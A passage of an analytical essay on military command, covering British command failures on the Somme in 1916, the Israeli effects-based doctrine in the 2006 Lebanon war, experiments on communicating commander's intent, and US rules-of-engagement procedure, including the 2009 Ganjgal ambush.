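Perdue, a retired US special forces sergeant major who teaches army operations, argues that the new weapons, the shortage of suitable shells and the strength of the defences do not explain the losses without a failure of command. He measures the attack against the US Army's principles of mission command and finds that it broke all of them. Junior leaders could see the uncut wire and the machine guns, but they had neither the authority nor the training to do anything except stay in formation and on schedule.

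The argument is persuasive about what happened after the first waves had failed. A brigade commander who was free to stop, and expected to, might have kept his later battalions in their trenches. The argument is much weaker on the first half-hour. More than 800 German guns were in working order, and the machine-gunners had survived in their dugouts. A battalion commander with complete freedom of method could have spread his men out or told them to run, but he could not have silenced the artillery. Only Haig and Rawlinson could decide how much trench the British guns had to bombard.

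The BEF had no radios that could keep advancing infantry in touch with their guns, so a battery commander had no reliable way of learning that the men he was supporting had fallen behind. With a shared timetable, the infantry at least knew when the shells would stop falling on the trench ahead, but the barrage moved on whether or not they had kept up. Robert Dunlop, another contributor to the forum thread, thinks this mattered more than anything the guns had done in the preceding week, because the fire lifted off the German trenches just as the British left their own. The BEF did not commonly try to suppress the defenders at the moment of assault until 1917.

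The lack of radios only partly explains the British style of command, because the Germans had much the same equipment and gave junior officers more freedom. But the two sides had different jobs that morning. Infantry crossing open ground behind a barrage needed to know what their artillery would do next, while a machine-gun crew defending its own trench could fight effectively without knowing.

Inexperience affected every level of command. The five men who commanded British armies in mid-1916 had commanded only divisions in 1914, and many of the divisional generals had started the war in charge of battalions. Mitchell (2013), in *An Inter-Disciplinary Study of Learning in the 32nd Division*, follows one fairly typical division that had to take the village of Thiepval on 1 July. He finds that the BEF's official principles already favoured decentralisation, but its commanders had not learned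 when to step in and when to leave a subordinate alone, which led to a "paralysis of command". The army later dealt with the problem largely by replacing divisional leaders, but it also issued more prescriptive doctrine, which helped inexperienced officers put the principles into practice. Since more prescription helped, too much of it was probably not the main fault.

### Commanders who varied the method

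Some units did not follow the standard pattern on 1 July. Smoke had been one of the few recognised successes at the battle of Loos in 1915, but Fourth Army's plan left its use to local commanders. Attacks that used it often succeeded, according to *Haig versus Rawlinson*, which gives the example of the 56th Division in the diversion at Gommecourt. However, the division could not stay in the German trenches it entered, and Conan Doyle records its "heavy losses".

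The use of smoke is usually described as an example of good local judgement, and it was. But the freedom to decide whether to use it also allowed other commanders to send their men across no man's land in plain view. A single line in the army's orders requiring smoke wherever the wind allowed would probably have saved lives, and Rawlinson's staff could have justified it from the experience of Loos.

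Near Thiepval, the leading battalions of the 36th (Ulster) Division left their trenches before 7:30 and lay down close to the German wire while the British guns were still shelling it. When the fire lifted, they had only a short distance to cover, and they overran the front trenches and went deep into the German position. The divisions on either side of them failed. Fourth Army's plan called for a cavalry breakthrough close to this point, but Farrell-Vinay points out that the plan included no way to confirm a breakthrough or report it. The cavalry never came, and the Ulstermen had to give up most of the ground by night.

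Their early start shows that a change of method could get infantry across no man's land, at least where the wire was cut. But to hold the ground they had won, they needed help from neighbouring units, artillery and reserves, none of which local initiative could supply.

In the far south, XIII Corps took Montauban. Its commander, Walter Congreve, had annoyed Rawlinson in April by foreseeing too many difficulties. Haig had suggested that French artillery might help Congreve attack the village. According to a contributor to the tumbi1 and phil andrade thread, Congreve then asked to go further because there was little resistance in front of him. Rawlinson refused. The same post quotes the historian Gary Sheffield, who thinks this refusal to go beyond "bite and hold" was disastrous.

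Holding back XIII Corps was the clearest case that day of a senior officer overruling a better-informed subordinate. There was a precedent at Neuve Chapelle, where the British had taken the village by 10:00 and commanders asked to press on ahead of schedule, but Rawlinson did not resume the advance until 15:30. The May pamphlet also advised against sending troops beyond an objective they had just taken. Nobody can know how far XIII Corps would have got, but holding it back did not cause the casualties further north, most of which had already happened.

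### The attack of 14 July

For the next twelve days Rawlinson let Fourth Army's subordinate commanders make a series of separate assaults without coordinating them, and the army suffered another 25,000 casualties. The corps and divisions had more say over when and where they fought than on 1 July, but they could not mass their artillery or distract the enemy for one another.

Rawlinson then took firmer control. For 14 July he planned a single attack by two corps in the southern third of his front, with limited objectives. He had only two-thirds of the guns available on 1 July, but *Haig versus Rawlinson* gives the length of trench under attack as one-eighteenth of the earlier figure. That works out at about twelve times as many guns per yard of trench, and the weight of fire was twice that of Neuve Chapelle. The guns had therefore been too few on 1 July largely because Haig and Rawlinson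 had given them so much trench to bombard.

The attackers also had to cross 1,500 yards of open ground. Rawlinson proposed to assemble them in no man's land during the night and attack at dawn. Haig objected strongly that the troops were not highly trained, that few of the staff had experience of such work, and that the manoeuvre "would hardly be considered possible" even in peacetime. This time Rawlinson's corps commanders backed him and he held out against Haig, although the Tactical Notes had warned against criticising superiors.

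Moving two divisions into position in the dark left little room for improvisation. The units had to find the right places, face the right way and start together, and the artillery had to hide the assembly and then suppress the German trenches. The infantry overran the German front line under a tightly controlled plan, in the same army and less than a fortnight after the disaster of 1 July, which makes it difficult to blame that disaster on detailed orders as such.

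Rawlinson spoiled part of the success by also attempting a breakthrough. He ordered three cavalry divisions to ride for a distant line once the infantry had completed their attack. Slippery ground and unbridged trenches kept most of the cavalry from even reaching their starting point, and the Germans easily stopped the rest. The British did not secure that line until 15 September. In the two months before then, Fourth Army went back to small attacks. It made 41, using on average 5 per cent of its available force in each, and lost 82,000 men.

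## Abstract orders in Lebanon, 2006, and tests of whether intent is understood

In southern Lebanon in 2006, some Israeli brigade commanders received orders that described the effect they should have on the enemy's mind. Unlike British infantry on the Somme, whose orders told them exactly what to do, these commanders had to guess what to attack. Their orders looked a little like mission command on paper, but some of the stated purposes were too abstract for anyone to act on.

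The war began on 12 July 2006, when fighters from Hezbollah, a Lebanese Shiite movement with its own army, crossed into Israel, killed three Israeli soldiers and abducted two. By the ceasefire on 14 August, Hezbollah had fired 3,790 rockets into Israel, about 250 of them in the closing hours. In *We Were Caught Unprepared*, a study for the US Army, Matthews (2008) blames Israel's poor performance partly on a doctrine that the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) had adopted three months before the war.

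### The doctrine of April 2006

Lieutenant General Dan Halutz, the first air force officer to become the IDF's chief of staff, signed the new doctrine in April 2006. It was about 170 pages long and drew on two bodies of theory.

One was effects-based operations (EBO), an American idea that grew out of the air campaigns of the 1990s. An effects-based plan starts from a change the planner wants in the enemy's behaviour and works back to the few targets whose loss should bring it about, such as headquarters, communications and supply. A conventional plan aims to destroy the enemy's forces or take ground. Precision weapons made EBO look practical, and its Israeli supporters came to think they would need few or no ground troops. The Americans had been more cautious, using effects-based bombing in Iraq in 2003 to prepare the way for a ground invasion.

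The other was Systemic Operational Design (SOD), a method of planning campaigns. Brigadier General Shimon Naveh and his colleagues developed it at the IDF's Operational Theory Research Institute, borrowing from systems theory, architecture and French philosophy. Przybyło (2023), in *Systemic Operational Design*, describes it as seven structured discussions that move from the general to the particular:

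1. *System framing.* The designers interpret what the political leaders want and decide how much of the world the problem takes in.
2. *Rival as rationale.* They study the enemy's goals, values and organisation as a system.
3. *Command as rationale.* They ask whether the existing chain of command suits the problem.
4. *Logistics as rationale.* They ask the same about supplies and other resources.
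5. *Operation framing.* They turn the political aim into an operation with an end state.
6. *Operational effects.* They choose which tensions in the enemy's system to exploit.
7. *Forms of function.* They give each effect a shape that planners can turn into tasks.

A battalion depends almost entirely on the last step, because only there do the designers produce something that soldiers can do.

Matthews's main source on the doctrine is Ron Tira, a former fighter pilot who served as a reservist in the air force's campaign planning department. Tira told him that the familiar order format of mission, commander's intent, forces and tasks had given way to headings such as "Strategic Purpose", "System Boundaries", "Campaign's Organizing Theme" and "Opposite System Rationale". He said that many experienced officers could not understand more than half of the document, and that air force officers responsible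 for planning effects-based campaigns could not understand its definition of such a campaign.

Halutz and his supporters also planned to abolish the division. Instead, they wanted a brigadier general to command a "Campaign Trend", a temporary mixture of brigades, aircraft and special forces assembled to produce one effect. They saw little use for training above brigade level and did not invest in it.

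### Orders that nobody could turn into actions

Tira thought field commanders need to hear "what do we occupy and what do we blow up". Under the new doctrine, they might receive orders to make the enemy "incoherent", to make him feel "chased down" or to achieve "standoff domination of the theatre". Tira said commanders given such orders did not know what to do and could not judge how well they were doing.

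A company commander can see whether his troops hold a crossroads, but he cannot tell whether Hezbollah has become "incoherent" unless somebody has told him what to look for, such as a fall in the number of rockets. The word also does not help him choose between actions, because blocking a road, shelling a village and hunting for a local commander might all make the enemy less coherent, and an officer with one battalion cannot do everything. Grant's instructions to Sherman in 1864 were also broad, but they named an army to break up and resources to damage, and Sherman could judge his progress on each.

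Hezbollah had also made itself hard to paralyse. It had organised its roughly 3,000 fighters south of the Litani River, which is some 20 to 30 kilometres from much of the border, into largely independent cells with weapons and food already in place. Rocket teams did not need instructions from a headquarters, so bombing headquarters did little to stop them.

Before the war, American officers had already struggled to turn a design into tasks. Przybyło describes a trial in which students at the US Army's School of Advanced Military Studies worked with Naveh to redesign two campaigns of the Second World War, the Allied landings in North Africa and the recapture of the Philippines. The small design team came to understand its problem better. But even without the pressure of combat, the planners who received the finished design had trouble implementing it, and the wider organisation gained little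 from what the designers had learned.

The institute's supporters could point to a success in the field. In April 2002, Israeli paratroopers under Aviv Kochavi attacked Palestinian fighters in Nablus by blasting through the walls between houses, which let them avoid the streets. Kochavi called this "inverse geometry". Przybyło objects that soldiers had used the same tactic in the Second World War and that Kochavi could have found it in a library. Whatever the theory contributed, the paratroopers had a concrete task to carry out.

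Tira thought that only the highest levels of command should have used the new vocabulary, while divisions and everyone below them kept the old terms. But the new vocabulary spread to the lower levels too. Few officers objected before the war, and one Israeli commentator thought many had kept quiet because they assumed they were not clever enough to understand it.

### Maroun al-Ras

Halutz expected to win the war from the air. When army commanders pressed him to call up the reserves in case he needed to invade, he compromised by letting the regular army make raids with battalions and brigades. According to Matthews, these raids were meant to create a "consciousness of victory" among Israelis and a "cognitive perception of defeat" in Hezbollah. One Israeli officer complained that raids were "risk without reward" and that the army should either occupy the whole area the rockets came from or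 stay out.

Kober (2008) says in *The Israel Defense Forces in the Second Lebanon War* that the first brigades had a more conventional mission, to destroy Hezbollah's positions along the border. Historians can therefore disagree about what the raids were for, even after several inquiries.

The first large raid began on 17 July near Maroun al-Ras, a village just inside Lebanon. Intelligence had told soldiers from Maglan, an elite unit, to expect "a tent and three Kalashnikovs". They found a hydraulic steel door leading to a network of tunnels, and by the next morning Hezbollah had almost surrounded them. Halutz asked what was wrong with the soldiers. Major General Udi Adam, who led Northern Command, answered that he had to send in more troops.

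Tanks from three brigades, an engineer battalion, a paratroop battalion and another elite unit, Egoz, joined the fight. On 19 July an anti-tank missile killed five Egoz soldiers sheltering in a house. The raid had become a battle for the village because the soldiers already there needed rescuing. That need was clear without interpreting the doctrine, but it did not determine what the larger force should do next.

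On 21 July the government called up reserves, but Halutz did not change his ground plan. The next day, a general on his staff told a reporter that the goal was not necessarily to eliminate every rocket but to "disrupt the military logic of Hezbollah". Matthews writes that many ground commanders were stunned and wondered what the war was for.

### Bint Jbeil

Bint Jbeil, a larger town north of Maroun al-Ras, mattered to Halutz as a symbol. Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, had made his victory speech there in 2000 after Israel withdrew from southern Lebanon. Halutz said capturing the town would "create a spectacle of victory".

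By 24 July, troops from the Golani infantry brigade and the 7th Armoured Brigade held positions overlooking Bint Jbeil, and on the 25th paratroopers began moving to block the northwest. Brigadier General Gal Hirsch, whose Division 91 ran the operation, announced that day that his forces controlled the town, although Hezbollah was still inside.

Halutz ordered Adam to "conquer Bint Jbeil" with one battalion. Adam replied that the old quarter alone had more than 5,000 houses, but Halutz insisted. At 05:30 on 26 July, Hezbollah fighters in the upper storeys fired on two companies of Golani's 51st Battalion, which were entering from the east after an artillery bombardment. In the first burst of shooting, they hit 30 men of C Company, a third of its strength. The battalion lost nine dead and 27 wounded, and evacuating them took all night. The IDF never fully secured the town.

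An order to conquer a town is concrete enough for any battalion commander to understand, and Adam understood it well enough to see that he had too few troops. But Halutz's purpose was symbolic, and a symbolic purpose does little to indicate how much of a town to take or how many soldiers to lose for it. Other commanders did not share that purpose. Adam's chief of staff at Northern Command, Shuky Shachrur, said that the troops had never intended to conquer Bint Jbeil, and that the goal was to control it from outside and raid particular targets. This fitted the idea, then fashionable in the IDF, that an army could control territory with firepower without occupying it. A company commander who lost contact with his battalion in the old quarter could have served Shachrur's purpose by pulling out and Halutz's by pressing on.

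The Israeli government appointed the Winograd Commission to investigate the war. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Soldiers fought bravely, in cause of a 'mistaken conception'*, the commission found that commanders throughout the chain of command had changed the orders for Bint Jbeil before the operation and again during the fighting. It accepted that commanders may disagree during planning, but found that these disagreements lasted through the battle and damaged field commanders' "ability to understand the goals of the operation". The Washington Times (2008) reported that the commission also criticized the raids in general, because soldiers and commanders could not see why they should risk their lives for places the army would soon leave.

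### Division 91's orders

The strongest evidence that the new language itself did harm comes from Hirsch's division. Hirsch had studied at Naveh's institute and wrote his orders in the new terms and format. Tira, who read them after the war, said the brigades could not possibly have understood them. Yoram Yair, a reserve major general who led an investigation into the division, reached a similar conclusion. According to Kober, Yair found that phrases such as "swarmed, multi-dimensional, simultaneous attack" had replaced simple objectives and missions.

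During the final offensive, which began on 11 August, the division was supposed to push west towards the coast but fell far short. An official investigation found that some of its orders set no time limit and some changed hourly. Brigade commanders did not know their goals or how long they had to reach them. One battalion stayed in the same place for several days, and when orders to advance finally came, its commander was confused and failed to carry them out.

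A former operations officer of a reserve reconnaissance battalion writes in The Cove, an Australian Army website, that his brigade headquarters never received a written or spoken operations order from Division 91. He says Hirsch briefed the brigade commander in person, and the division then sent contradictory directives, sometimes six or seven in a day. The battalion first crossed the border with instructions to take up positions, wait for orders and expect to stay about 24 hours, but it came out eight days later. Its officers' best guess was that they should look for Hezbollah and destroy it.

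The officer blames SOD, although he says he was never in the divisional headquarters. His account does not quite match Tira's. Tira found the written orders he read incomprehensible, while this officer's brigade received no written orders. Perhaps the division treated its brigades differently. Either way, seven contradictory directives a day would have confused a brigade even if Hirsch had written each one in the old format.

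### Other explanations for the failure

Division 162, further east, also did badly, though Matthews does not report the new vocabulary in its orders. For more than a week it repeatedly prepared to capture the village of Ghandouriyeh, but higher headquarters cancelled the operation each time. When 24 of its tanks finally crossed a valley called Wadi al-Saluki on 12 August, Hezbollah hit 11 of them with anti-tank missiles. Eight tank crewmen and four infantrymen died. None of the crews used their smoke screens, and the tanks and infantry did not coordinate. Naveh's teaching also had limited reach. Przybyło counts 105 officers who took the institute's courses between 1996 and 2002, and cites Israeli writers who thought its influence hardly extended beyond one of the three regional commands.

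Poor training explains much of what happened in the valley. The IDF had spent years policing the West Bank and Gaza, and some reserve tank crews had not trained in their tanks for three years or more. That work had also taught soldiers to shelter in houses from rifle fire. When reserve paratroopers did so in the Lebanese village of Debel, Hezbollah's anti-tank missiles killed nine of them and wounded 31 in one building.

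Halutz's faith in air power predated the doctrine. In 2002, as head of the air force, he said that "airpower alone can decide". The air force flew 11,897 combat sorties during the war, more than in the 1973 war against Egypt and Syria. It destroyed most of the long-range launchers early on but could not find the short-range ones. A month before the war, the air force's commander, Eliezer Shkedy, had warned during an exercise that his aircraft would hit no more than 1 to 3 per cent of the short-range rockets.

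Northern Command had prepared a large ground operation, Mey Marom, to occupy the launching areas, and Adam urged Halutz to use it. By 26 July two senior officers with air force backgrounds were also telling Halutz that a ground operation had become unavoidable, but he did not support one until about a week before the ceasefire. The delay also made the orders that did arrive harder to understand. The officer who wrote for The Cove says his brigade had studied a contingency plan for war with Hezbollah, written its own plans from it and rehearsed them in headquarters exercises. The IDF abandoned those plans when the call-up came, so officers lost the shared understanding that might have helped them make sense of a brief or garbled instruction.

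Prime Minister Ehud Olmert and his defence minister, Amir Peretz, had never run a large military operation. One soldier complained that his mission changed two or three times a day. Kober finds the two leaders' hesitation understandable, because the generals had led them to believe that the air force, with some help from special forces, could carry out most of the operation. Halutz told the General Staff not to treat the campaign as a war, yet he expected battlefield commanders to act as if they were in one.

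Many commanders also gave priority to avoiding casualties, though this was not in their orders. Yair's investigation found that their sense of responsibility for their soldiers' lives had outweighed their commitment to the mission. The head of the IDF's manpower branch said that one casualty had stopped an entire battle. Winograd found it hard to accept how far the fear of casualties had influenced senior commanders. An officer has two intents to follow if he is ordered to seize a village but knows that his superiors will judge him mainly by how many men he brings back.

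In Matthews's *CSI Interview* (2008), Naveh blames Halutz, arguing that he did not understand the doctrine he had signed and that most of the General Staff did not either. He calls Hirsch "the most creative thinker" and a victim of the affair. He answers the complaint that the theory was too hard by saying that wars are also hard and that officers need only "some intellectual stamina".

Some of this is fair. EBO was not Naveh's invention, the doctrine was three months old, and the IDF had closed his institute in 2005, so its leading figures were no longer there to teach it. Matthews allows that the core of SOD may have merit as a planning method. But Hirsch was one of Naveh's own students, and the best evidence of incomprehensible orders comes from his division. Officers who wanted to learn the theory had little to read. Israel's State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, found that the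 institute published nothing on systemic doctrine between 1993 and 2005. The institute's head explained that the language kept changing. Brigade commanders cannot be expected to master a vocabulary that its own teachers have not settled, and the officers who receive an order have to be able to understand it, however much stamina they ought to have.

The doctrine did not last long after the war. According to INSS's *The IDF implementing lessons learned from the second lebanon war* (2017), the IDF later published a new operations document, partly to answer criticism of the 2006 document.

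### An experiment with ordinary intent statements

Lawrence Shattuck, a US Army officer, tested whether stating intent in plain military language is enough for subordinates to understand it, as Lebanon might suggest. His study covered four active-duty battalion-sized units: two armoured, one mechanised infantry and one cavalry. He also wrote about the problem with David Woods in *Communication of Intent in Military Command and Control Systems* (2000).

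Shattuck gave each battalion commander a brigade order, based on a real training scenario, to defend an area and be ready to counterattack. The commander and his staff had a week to write their own order, including a statement of intent. Four company commanders in each battalion then had a week to write their orders and brief them back to the battalion commander. The battalion commanders knew that Shattuck was studying intent, but the company commanders thought they were practising writing orders.

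An investigator then wrote two situation reports for each battalion. In one, a company could not complete its mission but could still help achieve the battalion commander's larger aim. In the other, the company had finished its mission easily and had to decide what to do next. The intent statement contained enough information to guide the company commander in both cases. Each battalion commander first said what he would expect his company commanders to do. The company commanders then said what they would do, and the battalion commander judged whether their answers matched his own.

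Four company commanders in each of four battalions responded to two reports, making 32 decisions in all. The battalion commanders accepted 17 of them, or 53 per cent. Shattuck thought even that was generous. In three of the 17, the company commander had misread the situation and reached the right decision by coincidence. In another three, the decision was substantially different, but the battalion commander accepted it because the company commander was "thinking along the right lines". Without those six, the match rate falls to 11 out of 32, or 34 per cent.

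Company commanders who matched their superior's intent started by working out where friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to the intent statement and recognised that they had to coordinate with neighbouring units before moving. Those who failed mostly did not refer to the statement. Some refused to act without more information, and some stuck to their assigned task after an event in a neighbouring area had put the whole battalion's aim at risk. One decided to move his company without time to do so, which would have exposed its flank to the enemy. In some cases, company commanders and their superiors disagreed about the meaning of standard terms such as "delay".

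The company commanders had worked for their superiors for between one week and 21 months, and those who had served longer did no better. This is some evidence against the view that mutual understanding grows with time together, but with 16 company commanders the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

The figures are also a harsh measure of mission command, because Shattuck compared each decision with the one the battalion commander had in mind, and a different decision can serve the same purpose equally well. He did not test whether the mismatched decisions would have failed in battle. On the other hand, the officers had a week to study an order in their own professional language, and they were neither tired nor under fire. They had also briefed their plans to their commander, but this evidently had not exposed the misunderstandings. The intent statement matters mainly when the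 plan fails, and such a briefing covers what the company will do if it works.

Shattuck therefore proposed repeating the experiment as training. The battalion's second-in-command would write three to five reports in which the plan has broken down or succeeded too easily. He would film the commander explaining what he would expect from each subordinate, then film the subordinates' answers to the same reports, and they would all watch the recordings together. The exercise needs little more than a video camera, and it would reveal a disagreement about "delay" before anyone had to act on it.

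### What an intent statement should contain

Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies how people make decisions under pressure, collected 97 intent statements, which ranged from 21 to 484 words. Statements were often long because they included the plan. Joel Dotterer, a US Army captain, described company commanders in training whose guidance under the heading of intent was so long that it was hard to tell apart from the concept of the operation.

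Shattuck describes a brigade commander at the National Training Center in California who was proud of his clear intent statements. One long statement consisted mostly of tasks for each unit, so a unit that could not complete its task would also have failed to meet the intent. When a battalion commander later asked what his mission really was, the brigade commander grew frustrated and told him what to take care of, adding that otherwise another task force would "not be able to get through". This reply showed who depended on the battalion commander and for what, and Shattuck thought it was arguably the clearer statement.

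In his book *Sources of Power* (1998), Klein lists seven kinds of information that can help someone carry out another person's intent:

- the purpose of the task, meaning the higher goal it serves;
- the objective, or a picture of the result wanted;
- the sequence of steps in the plan;
- the reasons for the plan;
- the key decisions that may come up;
- *antigoals*, which are outcomes to avoid;
- constraints and other considerations.

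The US Army's purpose, key tasks and end state cover roughly the first two of the seven headings and part of the third. Knowing the reasons for a plan helps a subordinate recognise when it no longer makes sense, because he can see when one of them has stopped being true. In the invented bridge example, losing the crossings would have been an antigoal. Casualties were an unwritten antigoal in Lebanon, so each commander had to decide for himself how much of the mission to give up to avoid them. But a statement that covers all seven headings may be too long to remember under fire, and a commander still has to choose which ones matter for the job.

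Klein also describes a shorter script from Karl Weick, an organisational theorist. The leader says what he thinks the situation is, what he thinks the group should do, why, and what to watch for. He then asks the others to tell him what is unclear or will not work. This last step helps only if the leader is willing to change the order. For example, Adam told Halutz before the attack on Bint Jbeil that one battalion was not enough, but Halutz still sent only one.

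## How a commander asks for wider authority, and the battle of Ganjgal, 2009

A commander who thinks an order is mistaken can argue with the superior who gave it, as Adam did over Bint Jbeil. Rules of engagement (ROE) are harder to change, because the person who can change them may be several levels up and on another continent. Armed forces therefore have a written procedure for requesting changes. A commander under fire rarely has time for it and usually asks for something quicker, such as artillery support under the rules already in force. American and Afghan troops requested such support at Ganjgal, in eastern Afghanistan, in September 2009, but did not get it for most of the day.

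### From the law to a soldier's card

ROE come in layers, with the law at the bottom and, for US forces abroad, standing rules above it. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued these rules on 13 June 2005 as instruction CJCSI 3121.01B. Much of the instruction is secret, but the Department of Defense (2023) released a censored copy after a freedom of information request. Army lawyers still treated the 2005 text as current in *Rules of Engagement* (2020), a chapter of their *Operational Law Handbook*. In September 2025, Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, told senior officers that he wanted no more "overbearing" rules of engagement, but his speech did not itself amend the instruction.

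The Secretary of Defense approves the standing rules. A combatant commander, the senior officer in charge of US forces in a region such as the Middle East, can add rules for that region, and each operation then gets its own supplemental measures. Commanders further down may tighten the rules they receive but may not loosen them. For example, if a task force commander's rules do not limit unobserved artillery fire, meaning shells aimed at a place no observer can see, the commander may restrict it. Anyone who tightens rules the Secretary approved has to notify the Secretary.

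The top layer is a pocket card for soldiers. The Army's lawyers want short sentences with one idea in each, and either a date or a new card colour whenever the rules change. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) offers model cards that any country can use. Under these, soldiers must shout a warning if there is time, fire only aimed shots and use no more force than they need to end the threat.

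Soldiers cannot consult a card during a crisis, so they have to learn the rules in training. The Army's lawyers recommend exercises in which actors approach a checkpoint and become more aggressive, from insults to spitting to an attack with a knife or gun. In one exercise, an actor tries to steal ration packs. The soldiers may use force to stop the theft, but not deadly force. If the thief then threatens to kill a soldier, the soldier may shoot in self-defence, though still not to save the rations.

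### Two defaults

Nobody drafting ROE can list every weapon and situation, so armed forces need a default for whatever the rules leave out. The US standing rules are permissive. A commander may use any lawful weapon or tactic to accomplish the mission, unless it needs the Secretary's or the combatant commander's approval or a supplemental measure restricts it. The handbook by Cole and colleagues is restrictive. If the rules do not address an action, commanders must assume that they have no authority for it beyond self-defence. NATO and UN operations are also generally restrictive, and the force may do only what its approved list of rules allows.

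The United States uses both defaults. When its troops support the police or civil authorities at home, they follow separate standing rules for the use of force, and they need the Secretary's approval for any weapon or tactic that those rules do not already allow. Requiring approval is less risky at home, where soldiers work among their own citizens and usually have police nearby, than in a foreign war, where they are likely to meet situations that nobody in Washington foresaw.

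If the brigade in the invented bridge example had issued no rule about destroying bridges, the captain could have blown up the farm bridge under the US default, but not under the Sanremo one. The US default is permissive, so it does harm when the drafters forget to forbid something, such as destroying a bridge the brigade needs the next day. Under the restrictive Sanremo default, the harm comes when troops need an authority the drafters forgot to grant, and need it before anyone can answer a request. Requests of various kinds also mattered in Beirut in 1983, Rwanda in 1994 and Srebrenica in 1995.

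### Requesting a supplemental measure

Any US commander may request a supplemental measure. The staff usually see the need during planning, when they compare the mission with the existing rules and find the rules unclear, too restrictive or otherwise unsuitable. The unit's legal adviser often drafts the request, but the operations staff are responsible for ROE and must supply much of the content.

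Each measure has a number, which shows who may approve it.

| Measure | Who may approve it | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| 001–099 | The President or the Secretary of Defense | Permits something the standing rules hold back |
| 100–199 | The combatant commander, unless the Secretary withholds the power | Permits something the standing rules hold back |
| 200 and above | Subordinate commanders, unless a superior withholds the power | Restricts something commanders could otherwise do |

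In a sample message from the US instruction, a task force troubled by crime asks to use riot control agents, including pepper spray, to protect its people and buildings. This is measure 110, so the combatant commander can decide on the request. Commanders seldom need to ask permission to use ordinary weapons. The Army's lawyers advise them to be especially careful about requesting measures that need the Secretary's approval, because senior officials have already thought hard about those.

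The request follows a fixed format, which in the Sanremo version has five paragraphs: the reason for the request, the new rules wanted, any rules to cancel, the rules that remain in force, and other remarks. The writer has to explain why the unit needs the new rule and what will happen without it. Officers at higher headquarters will believe they have already provided suitable rules, so *Rules of Engagement* advises the writer to show them what they could not have foreseen, such as a new mission.

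The request then goes up the chain of command to someone with the power to approve it. Any headquarters on the way may refuse it, so a request that needs the Secretary of Defense's decision may never reach the Secretary. A lawyer higher up may also reply that the unit already has the authority it wants.

The answer is sent down the chain of command as a numbered message, and each headquarters may add restrictions before passing it on. In the Sanremo format, every message lists all the rules in force, so a commander needs to keep only the latest one. A superior can also approve a rule but require the subordinate to get specific permission before using it. That permission may cover a single case, or a set period, area or mission.

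Cole and colleagues include a fictional exchange in which a naval force enforcing sanctions asks for two new rules. One would allow it to use force against anyone who forcibly interferes with its mission, and the other would allow it to enter a neighbouring country's territorial sea to disrupt smuggling. Its superior grants the first but refuses the second because the UN Secretary-General is about to take diplomatic action. A commander at sea could easily have been unaware of the planned diplomacy, even with full knowledge of the smuggling.

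### What the commander may do while waiting

Until a request for wider authority is answered, the existing rules apply. US unit commanders also keep the right and obligation to defend their units against a hostile act or hostile intent, and no supplemental measure can remove either. They may use enough force to respond decisively, even if it is more intense than the attack, but its nature, duration and scope must not exceed what the response requires. A unit commander may, however, limit how individual soldiers in the unit defend themselves.

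Some other countries treat unit self-defence as a right but not an obligation, and some allow higher authority to limit it. If a multinational force's ROE seem to conflict with the right of self-defence of US troops in the force, the troops refer the question up the US chain of command and follow the US rules in the meantime.

Suppose a US battalion is based 300 metres from a clinic with 14 foreign medical staff. A militia has threatened them. Under the US rules, only the President or the Secretary of Defense may authorise troops to defend foreign nationals, so the battalion sends this request:

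> ROE request, serial three.
>
> 1. Reason: Armed men threatened the clinic on 4 and 6 May and said they would return on 9 May. The current rules let us defend US forces but not the foreign staff. Without a change, our soldiers may have to watch an attack they could stop.
> 2. New rule requested: Use of force, up to and including deadly force, to defend the 14 staff inside the clinic grounds against a hostile act or hostile intent.
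> 3. Rules cancelled: None.
> 4. Rules remaining in force: [full list]
> 5. Remarks: We need an answer by 18:00 on 8 May.

Meanwhile, the battalion commander can offer the staff shelter on the base or, if the battalion's orders allow it, post a squad at the clinic gate. If the militia fires on the squad, the soldiers may fire back. But if the militiamen walk round the squad and drag out a nurse, the soldiers have no clear authority to shoot to protect her. They would have a better case for shooting if their orders made protecting the clinic part of the mission, because the US definition of a hostile act includes force used directly to impede a mission.

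The Secretary approves the request on 8 May. The task force forwards the approval but adds a ban on mortar fire near the clinic. The battalion prints new cards, and its sergeants rehearse the new rules with the soldiers that evening. If the answer had taken two days longer, the battalion would have faced the militia under the old rules.

### Ganjgal, 8 September 2009

The elders of Ganjgal had publicly disavowed the Taliban. About 90 Afghan soldiers and border police, with about a dozen American trainers, set out to search the village and then meet the elders. Just after dawn, insurgents in the village and on the surrounding slopes ambushed them with mortars, rockets and machine guns. Combined Joint Task Force-82's *Ganjgal investigation findings released* (2010) gives a reported figure of 100 to 150 attackers, but the narrative for one soldier's medal gives a figure of up to 60. Five Americans,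 eight Afghan soldiers and an Afghan interpreter died. One of the Americans, a sergeant, died of his wounds the following month.

*Officers Absent as Afghan Ambush Killed Five US Troops*, a McClatchy news report reprinted by Truthout, quotes the executive summary of the military's investigation. The trainers' requests for support went to an operations centre at Forward Operating Base Joyce. The base commander was on leave and his deputy was elsewhere. The two majors who were the senior officers present kept leaving the centre, and they left a night-shift captain in charge for more than four hours after the fighting began.

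The artillery fired four salvoes in the first hour, three of them ineffective. The centre then authorised no more from 6:39 a.m. until 4:15 p.m., despite repeated requests. One of the majors said he refused because he did not know where all the friendly troops were, the targets were close to the village, the radio messages were garbled, and some requests were inaccurate or incomplete. The investigators accepted that heavy radio traffic might have caused some confusion, but not that it explained more than nine hours without artillery.

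An officer refused to send a helicopter gunship that was minutes away because the request had not come through brigade headquarters and the helicopter was assigned to another operation. Properly authorised air support took more than an hour to arrive, and the investigators thought it highly probable that three Marines and a Navy corpsman died during that time. They called the refusal "technically correct on procedural grounds" but "devastating in its consequences". They also criticised the majors for not sending a relief force, and three officers received reprimands.

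The US standing rules allowed the weapons the trainers wanted, so the trainers were not requesting a supplemental measure. A directive restricted the use of those weapons but made an exception for self-defence.

### The directive and the officers who applied it

General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the NATO-led International Security Assistance Force (ISAF), had issued the directive that July to reduce civilian deaths. The public text, ICRC's *Tactical Directive on the Employment of Force*, allowed air strikes and artillery or mortar fire on residential compounds only under very limited conditions, which he kept secret. It added that commanders could still protect their troops in self-defence if they determined that no other options would work. U.S. Air Force's *Directive re-emphasizes protecting Afghan civilians* gives the example of Taliban fighters taking cover in a compound. The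 troops could break contact and wait them out instead of calling for an air strike.

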